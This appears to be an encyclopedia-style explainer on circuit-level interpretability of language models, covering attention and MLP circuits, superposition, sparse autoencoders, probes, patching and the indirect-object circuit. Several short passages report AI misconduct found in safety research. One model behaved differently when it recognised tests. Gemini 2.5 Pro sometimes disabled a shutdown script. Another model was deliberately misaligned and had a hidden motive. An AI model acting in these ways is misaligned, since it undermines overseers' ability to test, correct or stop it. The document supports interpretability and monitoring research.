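# Circuit-level interpretability of language models: explaining behaviour through weights and computational graphs

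## Activations, weights and the computational graph of a transformer

Circuit-level interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network, here a language model, interact to produce its output. It is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the wider effort to reverse-engineer trained networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this effort to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. A *circuit* is a part of the network's computation that, according to the researchers who found it, carries out a particular behaviour, such as completing an acronym or repeating a name from earlier in the text.

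The term "circuit" comes from work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, neuron by neuron. A neuron in such a network takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before it and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Some of InceptionV1's neurons respond to curves at a particular angle, and they get much of their input from simpler curve detectors one step earlier. The weights between an early detector and a later one of the same orientation include positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve, while those from early detectors of the opposite orientation are negative along the same line. The weights can therefore be read as a procedure for finding a curve. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are neurons (or combinations of neurons)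 and whose edges are the weights between them. They also thought claims about circuits were unusually easy to refute, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

Language models needed a new analysis because nearly all of them are transformers, which have attention heads, absent from InceptionV1, and a shared vector through which all layers communicate. Elhage and colleagues worked out the algebra for transformers on very small models, with at most two layers and no MLP layers (the feed-forward part of a transformer, described below). Most of the vocabulary in use today comes from their work. Much of the later work has gone into MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

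### From a token to a prediction

A language model takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

A transformer first replaces each token, such as "Barack", with its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) learned in training. This vector is the starting state of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and writes to. Reading means multiplying the stream by a matrix of weights, and writing means adding a vector to it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It passes through a series of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP block, which works on one position at a time. After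 the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

Because blocks only ever add to the stream, its final state is a plain sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the consequence out in full:

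logits = unembedding × (embedding + all attention head outputs + all MLP outputs)

Multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, so one can calculate separately how much the embedding, each head and each MLP block added directly to the score of "Obama". Elhage and colleagues studied a model with no layers, which has only the embedding's term. The best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A full-sized model still has this direct path, in addition to the contributions of its layers.

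The formula omits layer normalisation, which rescales the stream's vector to a standard size before each block (many recent models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm). The scaling factor depends on the vector itself, so the block's input is no longer a linear function of the terms in the sum. Researchers usually handle this by fixing the factor at its value for the input being studied and folding the rest of the operation into the neighbouring weights.

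### Attention heads

An attention block contains several heads. They work in parallel, and each adds its own result to the stream. For the current position i, a head multiplies the residual vector x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a *query*. For that position and every earlier one, j, it multiplies x_j by a second matrix W_K to get a *key*, and by a third, W_V, to get a *value*. The dot product of query and key is the attention score for that pair of positions. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights A_ij that sum to one over j, and a last matrix, W_O, converts the weighted average of the values back into a vector the size of the residual stream:

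score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √(size of the head)

output at i = sum over j of A_ij × W_O W_V x_j

The four matrices matter only in pairs. W_Q and W_K together determine where the head attends, and Elhage and colleagues call this pair the *QK circuit*. W_O and W_V together determine what the head adds to the stream once it attends somewhere, and this is the *OV circuit*. (The word "circuit" is a little looser here than in the definition above, but the names have stuck.)

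Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate the division between a head's QK and OV parts with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the QK part of one head gives a high score to the position of "Sally". The OV part copies information about "Sally" into the current position, where it raises the logit for "Sally" as the next token. This takes two heads in sequence, because nothing in the token "Sally" itself matches "Aunt". An earlier head must first add information about the preceding token to the stream at "Sally", and the later head's keys then use that information.

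The split between QK and OV also produces recognisable mistakes. Elhage and colleagues point out that if a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the QK part handles the pair "keep" and "in", the OV part handles the pair "keep" and "mind", and no part handles all three words together. The researchers often found such errors in one-layer models.

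The same separation leads to a common technique, in which researchers run the model once, record the attention weights, and then treat them as constants. With its attention weights fixed, a head is a linear map from the residual stream at one position to the residual stream at another. However, this analysis does not explain why the head attended where it did.

### MLP neurons

The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) cannot move anything between positions. It is a bank of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron has a *read vector* and a *write vector*, both fixed by training, with a nonlinear function g in between:

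activation = g(read vector · x)

addition to the stream = activation × write vector

The dot product measures how far the stream x points in the neuron's read direction. The function g then suppresses negative results, either by setting them to zero (ReLU) or by applying a smoother curve of roughly that shape. The output is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its write vector, whose direction is the same for every input, by this number and adds the result to the stream.

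In a toy example, the residual stream has three dimensions and a value of (1, 5, 1), and a neuron has read vector (1, 0, 1). Their dot product is 2, and ReLU leaves it at 2. If the neuron's write vector is (1, 2, 0), the neuron adds (2, 4, 0) to the stream.

Many current models use neurons with two read vectors instead of one. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes this design in the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The model takes the dot product of each read vector with the stream, passes one result (the gate) through the nonlinearity, and multiplies it by the other result. Because the other result can be positive or negative, the same neuron can add its write vector on one token and subtract it on another. The neuron's output is still a fixed write vector multiplied by a number that varies with the input, which is how *Every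 Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the neurons of four such models.

### Virtual weights, and three things one can study

No parameter in the model directly links a neuron in layer 3 to a neuron in layer 10. They interact all the same, because the second reads from the stream what the first put there, and the strength of this link follows from the two vectors. Suppose the neuron from the example above, with write vector (1, 2, 0), sits in the earlier layer, and a neuron in the later layer has read vector (0.5, 1, 3). Their dot product is

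1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2.5

This is the *virtual weight* between the two neurons. With an activation of 2, the earlier neuron contributes 2 × 2.5 = 5 to the later neuron's input, before the nonlinearity. The later neuron is most sensitive to the third dimension, but this doesn't affect the result because the earlier neuron writes nothing there. Elhage and colleagues define virtual weights between whole layers in the same way, multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of another. When the two neurons are at different token positions, an attention head has to connect them, so the head's OV matrix, scaled by the attention weight, is placed between the two vectors in the product.

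The 2 in this example is an *activation*, which holds for one token in one text and will be different for the next token. The 2.5 comes from the *weights* and is the same for every text. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives the example of a sequence of 11 tokens, which takes 11 passes through the same parameters and so produces 11 sets of activations from one set of weights. The 5 is the strength of an edge in the *computational graph*, the network of operations that turns input into output, evaluated here on a particular input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calculates the value of an edge in the same way, by multiplying the source activation by the virtual weight. If the earlier neuron had been inactive, the graph for that prompt would not have contained this edge, but the virtual weight would still have been 2.5.

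This makes a graph for one prompt much smaller than a full account of the weights, but the graph explains only that prompt. A full account of the weights has to cover every prompt, which makes it unwieldy. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, examines a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The same model has about 331 million virtual weights, because each pair of endpoints gets a separate number. Many of these are "interference weights" that do nothing useful.

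### Features and superposition

The nodes of the graph can be attention heads and neurons, and the survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) describes circuits in those terms. But a head or neuron may not correspond to anything a person can name, so many researchers build circuits from *features*, which are directions or units in a model's activations that correspond to a recognisable property of the input or output.

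The definition of a feature is not fully settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper uses the last, which it acknowledges is slightly circular. The idea that features are directions goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", which suggests that one direction represents gender. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis.

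Features may align with individual neurons in the MLP block, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, but this is not guaranteed. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that touches it, and get identical outputs. Even in MLP blocks, some neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. In language models the problem looked severe for years. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of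 GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's behaviour.

The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. To see when superposition occurs, Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

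The overlap makes features interfere with one another. Neighbouring arms of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference does little harm while features are rarely active together, and the nonlinearity can filter some of it out. Superposition is distinct from polysemanticity. It concerns how many features a space holds, so it can occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons to be polysemantic. Researchers disagree about how far superposition makes the neurons of language models unreadable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the more favourable view of neurons' readability.

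If features overlap, a tool that pulls them apart is welcome. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

activation vector ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The directions d form the dictionary, which has many more entries than the vector has dimensions. On any given token, nearly all the strengths f are zero. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and having many active entries. Researchers then label an entry by reading the texts on which its strength is high. An SAE decomposes the activations at one place in the model but does not describe the computation that produced them. To describe that computation, researchers developed the transcoder, a related network that approximates an MLP layer's output from its input.

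### Ablation

Researchers check whether part of a model matters by removing it and observing what changes, a method called *ablation*. The simplest version sets an activation to zero during a run. Researchers can also replace the activation with its average over many texts, or with its value on a different prompt. Software such as the open-source library TransformerLens lets them do this at almost any point in a model.

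An ablation measures a neuron's indirect effects as well as the direct effect that a virtual weight describes. In the worked example, setting the earlier neuron to zero removes its direct contribution of 5 to the later neuron. But the layers in between read from the same stream, and some of them will now write something different, so the later neuron's input may fall by more or less than 5, or even rise.

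## The case for looking beyond activations, and the case against

Most tools for looking inside language models, including sparse autoencoders and probes, work on activations alone. A *probe*, the older and simpler of the two, is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. A linear probe is a single vector w, and its score for an activation x is the dot product w · x. Researchers who want to go further and study circuits and weights argue that activations alone don't establish which information a model uses, which features belong to the model and which to its data, how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, or how to edit it. Some of these arguments are stronger than others, and activation tools now work well enough that there is also a serious case against going further.

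### Present, used and computed

A probe succeeds when a small classifier can extract a property from an activation. Later layers may not use that information, and different computations can produce the same activation. An accurate probe therefore shows neither that the model uses the information nor how the model computed it. The same is true of an SAE feature whose strength tracks the property.

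A probe may also learn to predict a property itself instead of reading it from the activations. A probe for parts of speech, for example, could score well by memorising which words are nouns. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task in which researchers give each word a random label and measure how well a probe learns the labels. It also describes a more direct test by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find a property's direction, removed that direction from the activations, and measured the change in the model's performance. Probe accuracy did not reliably predict the size of that change. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that information is absent, because information can be present without being linearly decodable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) mentions a nonlinear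 probe that recovers sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses the information that a probe can find in its activations. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used an SAE to express its layer 20 activations in terms of 16,384 features. They ranked these features by how closely each aligned with the vector of a published truth probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

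These numbers support the argument, though less than they seem to. The shared features were chosen partly for their estimated influence on the answer, so it is not surprising that they flipped more answers. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference shrank to 12% against 8.5%. Ranking features by alignment also ignores how strongly each one fires. A selection that took this into account flipped 17.6%, so part of the problem is reading a probe's vector without looking at the activations it multiplies.

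Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a sharper split between the features that drive a probe's score and those that drive the next token. They built attribution graphs, which trace how strongly features influence a chosen number, for the probe's score and for the next token's logit. For a toxicity probe on Gemma-2-2B, ablating the features that appeared only in the probe's graph cut the average score from about 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Ablating those that appeared only in the token's graph changed the token every time and left the score at about 102. The split was less clean for truthfulness, where ablating the probe-only features changed a quarter of the next tokens. But these tests cover only the next token, and a model that has just read a slur quoted in a harassment report may predict "removed" next and use the information about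 toxicity ten tokens later.

An ablation can show whether the model uses a piece of information for a given output, and it needs only activations. It can't show how the model computed that information, but Palit and colleagues' graphs show some of this. Much of the toxicity score came from two first-layer features, one for insults about people's mental capacity and one for expletives and slurs. Anyone using this probe would want to know that it depends so heavily on vocabulary, which its accuracy figure doesn't show.

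### Features of the activations and features of the model

An SAE's dictionary summarises the activations it was trained on. Those activations depend on both the model and the texts run through it, which have their own structure. A feature in the dictionary may therefore reflect a pattern in the data that the model never uses. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) make this argument at length in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish "features of the activations", which compactly describe the activations at one layer, from "features of the model", which make the model's whole computation as simple as possible to describe.

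In the simplest example, a network takes two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, but every pair (x, y) in the data happens to fall on a complicated curve. The activations will trace this curve, or a transformed version of it, and a researcher who studies them may well report the curve as something the network represents, even though nothing in the network's computation depends on it.

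A subtler case is a layer of ten neurons that together approximate x². The output weights read only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, so the nine directions orthogonal to it don't affect the output. An SAE trained on the activations has no information about which direction matters. One commenter replied that gradients would identify the direction. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that gradients contain information about the later computation, so using them no longer counts as studying activations in isolation. They say the same of transcoders, which are trained on a layer's input and output together, although they expect ordinary transcoders to have similar problems.

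The resulting features may not look obviously wrong, and a readable feature is weak evidence of a learned computation. Researchers often grade a dictionary by having a language model explain each feature and measuring how well the explanation agrees with the feature's activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores fail to separate trained models from models with random weights.

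The best-known of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples has a layer that represents four objects: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. Suppose later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four entries will still learn one entry per object, because then only one entry is active at a time, whereas separate entries for colour and shape would need two. Some commenters thought this was harmless, since "red square" is a perfectly good description and one can recover the influence of "red" by adding up the influence of the red square and the red circle. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that one could defend raw neurons in the same way, since they too contain everything the model represents, only broken down differently, and that the whole task is to find the breakdown the model uses. That seems right if the aim is to explain the computation, but it matters much less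 if the aim is to learn which concepts are present. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that their examples are not conclusive.

### Three kinds of sparsity

The coloured shapes show that a description can be simple in one respect and complicated in another. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, distinguishes three properties that all go by the name of sparsity:

- *Activation sparsity* means that each feature is active only occasionally. This is what SAE training rewards.
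- *Circuit sparsity* means that most features have no connection to most other features.
- *Weight sparsity* means that most of the model's weights are exactly zero.

Take ten colours and ten shapes instead of two of each. A dictionary with one entry per combination has 100 entries, and a given object activates one of them. A dictionary with separate entries for colours and shapes has only 20, and an object activates two. By activation sparsity the dictionary of combinations wins. But now consider a later neuron that responds to anything red. It needs ten connections to the dictionary of combinations, one for each red shape, and a single connection to the other dictionary. By circuit sparsity the separate entries win, and by a wide margin. (The count of active entries can also go the other way. If three colours and three shapes are active together and every pairing counts, the combinations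 need nine active entries and the separate dictionary six. Either way, the count doesn't reveal which breakdown the model uses.)

Activation sparsity keeps the graph for a single prompt small, but it does not reduce the number of virtual weights that an account of the whole model would have to cover. Researchers can aim for circuit sparsity directly by penalising connections when they train the dictionaries, as with Jacobian SAEs. Weight sparsity, where most of the model's weights are zero, also removes most connections, provided one treats the model's own neurons and residual channels as the features. Gao values this approach because it guarantees sparse interactions without any interference weights. However, such models take a great deal of compute to train.

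### Inputs nobody has tried

Recorded activations cover only the inputs that someone has run, but the model uses the same weights on every input. An explanation based on weights might therefore predict behaviour in new situations where one based on recorded activations would fail. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin et al., 2026) gives this as one reason for studying parameters.

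A very small example shows what they have in mind. A unit computes a weighted sum of two inputs, x1 and x2, and in all the available data the two inputs are equal. Perhaps x1 registers that a text is in French and x2 that it contains accented letters, and every French text in the collection has accents while no other text does. Three units with quite different weights then behave as follows:

| Input (x1, x2) | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0, 1) | Weights (5, −4) |
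|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 5 |

On the data, the activations are identical, as they would be for any pair of weights that adds up to 1. No probe or SAE could use the recorded activations to tell the three units apart, however much data it had. But only the first two units have a simple meaning, with one detecting French and the other detecting accents. The three units give different activations for a French message typed without accents, which is the input (1, 0).

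However, a researcher can find this out without looking at the weights, either by writing a French sentence without accents or by running the model on an ordinary one and overwriting x2 with zero. The unit then outputs 1, 0 or 5, which in this linear case is its first weight. The example proves that passive recordings are not enough, but it doesn't prove that researchers need more than interventions on activations, which are already standard in activation-based work.

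The remaining argument is practical. Researchers can learn only from the interventions they think to make. With just two inputs, x1 and x2, it is easy to think of separating them. But twenty inputs that can each be on or off have 1,048,576 combinations, and when a nonlinearity follows the sum, testing the inputs one at a time can miss their combined effects. The weights include every connection, whether or not researchers suspected it was there.

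In a full-sized model, this advantage is smaller than it sounds. A unit's inputs come from earlier layers, so one can't tell from its weights whether any text can produce the combination (1, 0). Learning that x1 stands for French also requires looking at texts. One commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's essay argued that however well one knows the weights of a classifier that separates A from B, one can't judge whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. Methods that start from weights also use data. Braun and colleagues decide which parts of the weights matter by ablating them while the model processes a text corpus. As with an SAE, one then has to test whether their explanations carry over to very different text.

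### Changing one thing and nothing else

An engineer might want to edit a model's weights to change one behaviour and leave everything else as it was. A weight may contribute to many behaviours, and activations don't show which weights contribute to which behaviours. Precise edits therefore seem to require an explanation in terms of weights.

There is some evidence that such an explanation makes edits possible. *Paper Summary*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how Braun and colleagues used a method called VPD to split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into parts. One part recognised the eyes of emoticons such as ":(" and "=)". The researchers rewrote its output to favour the letter "o", and the model began to predict shocked faces for all emoticons, with no further training.

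The premise about necessity is the weak one. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of the desired behaviour, also changes the weights, and it requires no knowledge of what any of them do. According to Goodfire, the emoticon edit had side effects about as low as those of fine-tuning but did not perform as well. It was the first edit the team tried, so the gap may close. Knowing which weights do what could also let an engineer predict the side effects of a change before making it, but one successful edit in a small model is not much evidence of that.

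### What activation tools already do

If the purpose is detection, much of the first argument doesn't apply. Someone who wants to know whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack needs the information to be present in the activations, but doesn't need the model to use it.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. Having a second language model read every conversation instead can double the cost of running the system, while a probe adds almost nothing because the model computes the activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their best probes performed about as well as classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They got better results still by using the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and passing the uncertain 8% of cases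 to Flash. Probes can also be faster. In the comparison reported in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), probes score each token as it arrives, while the language-model classifiers need a separate call for each chunk of text.

Kramár and colleagues had to deal with probes that did poorly on unfamiliar input. Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, where averaging over thousands of tokens can hide a few harmful lines. The researchers largely fixed this by using the highest-scoring token instead of an average and by training on more varied data, and they did not need to know how Gemini computes anything. But their changes did little against attackers who adapt to the probe, and these attackers are the people most likely to produce inputs that nobody has tried.

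Some tools now describe activations in words, which can help with questions that no one has thought to train a probe on. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about activations, mainly those of the model they were built from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for questions by training two copies of a model together. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The first copy gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. In the models studied, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

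This works on very large models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it switched languages. That led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test, in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

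The descriptions can be false, though. They sometimes mention phrases that don't appear in the text, and the researchers read them for recurring themes rather than for single claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that existing benchmarks for such tools can be solved from the conversation transcript alone, without access to activations. The describing model may also report its own knowledge instead of what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main cases by other means, including steering and attribution graphs. They also state that their tool currently gives no insight into the algorithms a model implements. That limitation hardly mattered for the Russian replies, because the description was enough to find the bad data.

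### The pragmatic position

Successes like these have persuaded some prominent circuit researchers to change their approach. In late 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team's essay explaining the change, recommends choosing a concrete task that tracks a real safety problem, trying the simplest methods first, and developing complicated ones only when those fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes".

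In the team's main example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers responded with *steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations during a run, or subtracting one. They subtracted a vector associated with being tested, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. SAEs did no better at this than the simple vector, despite years of work on them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses the same case to argue for measuring research against objective tasks.

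The example makes a stronger case about usefulness than about understanding. The DeepMind essay acknowledges in a note that the vector might have contained something related to misalignment itself, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. The team doubts this happened, but ruling it out requires some idea of what the vector does inside the model, which is the kind of question circuit research tries to answer.

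DeepMind's own experience with SAEs was also a major factor. The team had predicted that probes built on SAE features would generalise better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody was looking for. In another investigation, the team did not need to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

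The essay calls near-complete reverse-engineering "far out of reach" but doesn't rule out that it could work with more time and investment, and the team wants it to be one bet among many. This position reflects the team's view that networks have some legible structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics on which little progress has been made. Some readers objected that the most important scientific discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful. The team concedes that this might be true, and some of its members would give more weight to such work than others would.

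Gao replied in December 2025 with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. Gao argues that researchers keep finding simpler circuits with more rigorous evidence behind them, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to debug. Few critics would dispute that understanding helps with debugging, but they object that the value of a complete explanation is no reason to expect that anyone can get one.

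## Finding circuits of heads and layers by intervention

The oldest way to find a circuit in a language model is to change one part at a time and see how the output changes. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this method to explain how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, picks the right name to complete a sentence. Their circuit is still the standard test case for new methods.

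### Patching one component at a time

The task is *indirect object identification*. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the next token should be "Mary". The search for a circuit then has five steps:

1. **Choose a contrasting prompt.** It has the same form but lacks the information that settles the answer. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to".
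2. **Define a score.** They used the *logit difference*, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both names equally cancels out. The average over 100,000 prompts was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".
3. **Draw the model as a graph.** The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. Each node has an edge to every node in later layers, because they all read from the same residual stream.
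4. **Replace one signal.** Run the model on the contrasting prompt and save its activations. Then run it on the original prompt, but overwrite one node's output with the saved value and let the later layers recompute.
5. **Keep what matters.** If the score changes a lot, the node is a candidate for the circuit.

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation in one run of the model with its activation from another run, and it works in both directions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the term "noising" for putting a contrasting activation into the original run, which shows whether the component is necessary. "Denoising" puts an original activation into the contrasting run, which shows whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer.

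Noising and denoising can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, noising one changes nothing, but denoising one restores the answer completely. If the answer requires both heads, noising one destroys it and denoising one has no effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked GPT-2 small's heads both ways. The rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the contrasting prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.51 when it introduced three new ones. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three new names was only 0.15. The results can differ because a head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing, and it processes a different prompt in each direction.

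Like other ablations, activation patching mixes a head's direct and indirect effects. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to isolate one route. To measure how head A affects head B directly, they first saved the activations from both prompts. They then ran the original prompt with A's output taken from the contrasting prompt and every other head frozen at its original value, and recorded the input that B would have received. In a final run on the original prompt, they changed only that input to B and let everything after B recompute. Any drop in the score must come from the path from A to B. (The MLP layers between A and B are not frozen, so the path includes them.)

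### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. Path patching showed that only a few heads had a large direct effect on the logit difference. Three of these attended from the final "to" to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59, and seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this, the researchers multiplied the early residual stream at a name by each head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads *name movers*.

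The next question was why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Path patching into their queries led to four more heads, and path patching into the values of those four led to heads that detect the repeated "John". The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, listed here roughly in the order in which information flows:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
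| Previous token | 2 | "went" | Record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and give a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
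| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

In effect, the circuit finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. The negative name movers make that output less likely, and Wang and colleagues speculated that they keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

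The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") show how detailed such an explanation can get. Their output contains two signals, one for which name to avoid and another for which position to avoid. The researchers separated them by patching in outputs from prompts where only one signal was different. The resulting logit differences approximately followed the formula

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

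where each signal is 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is inverted, and an unrelated name counts as 0. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. With both signals inverted, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

If the circuit works by ruling out repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should make the model fail more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of the same trick without knowing the circuit.

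### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues removed heads by *mean ablation*, which replaces a head's output with its average over contrasting prompts built from the same sentence template. This removes information about the particular names but keeps the fact that there are names. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference that remains after removing every head outside the set in question. They defined three criteria:

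- *Faithfulness* requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, so that the circuit performs about as well as the full model.
- *Completeness* requires |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. The circuit and the model should still match after both lose the same heads.
- *Minimality* requires that for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large. Each head should matter in at least one situation.

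Faithfulness in this sense compares only outputs. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits that can each do the task, and a researcher finds only one of them. That circuit is perfectly faithful, but the completeness test detects the omission. When K is the whole circuit, removing it leaves nothing of the researcher's explanation, while the model still gets the answer right through the other circuit.

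The 26 heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so they preserved 87% of the original logit difference of 3.56. Every head passed the minimality test, although some contributed as little as 1%. The completeness results were weaker. The gap was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads, but a search for the worst K found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The sets that produced these large gaps mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

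A smaller circuit, without the backup or negative heads, was more faithful than the full one, with a gap of only 0.1. But it left out ten heads that affect the answer and did clearly worse on the easier completeness tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the scores also depend on the ablation method and the metric.

### Backup heads and self-repair

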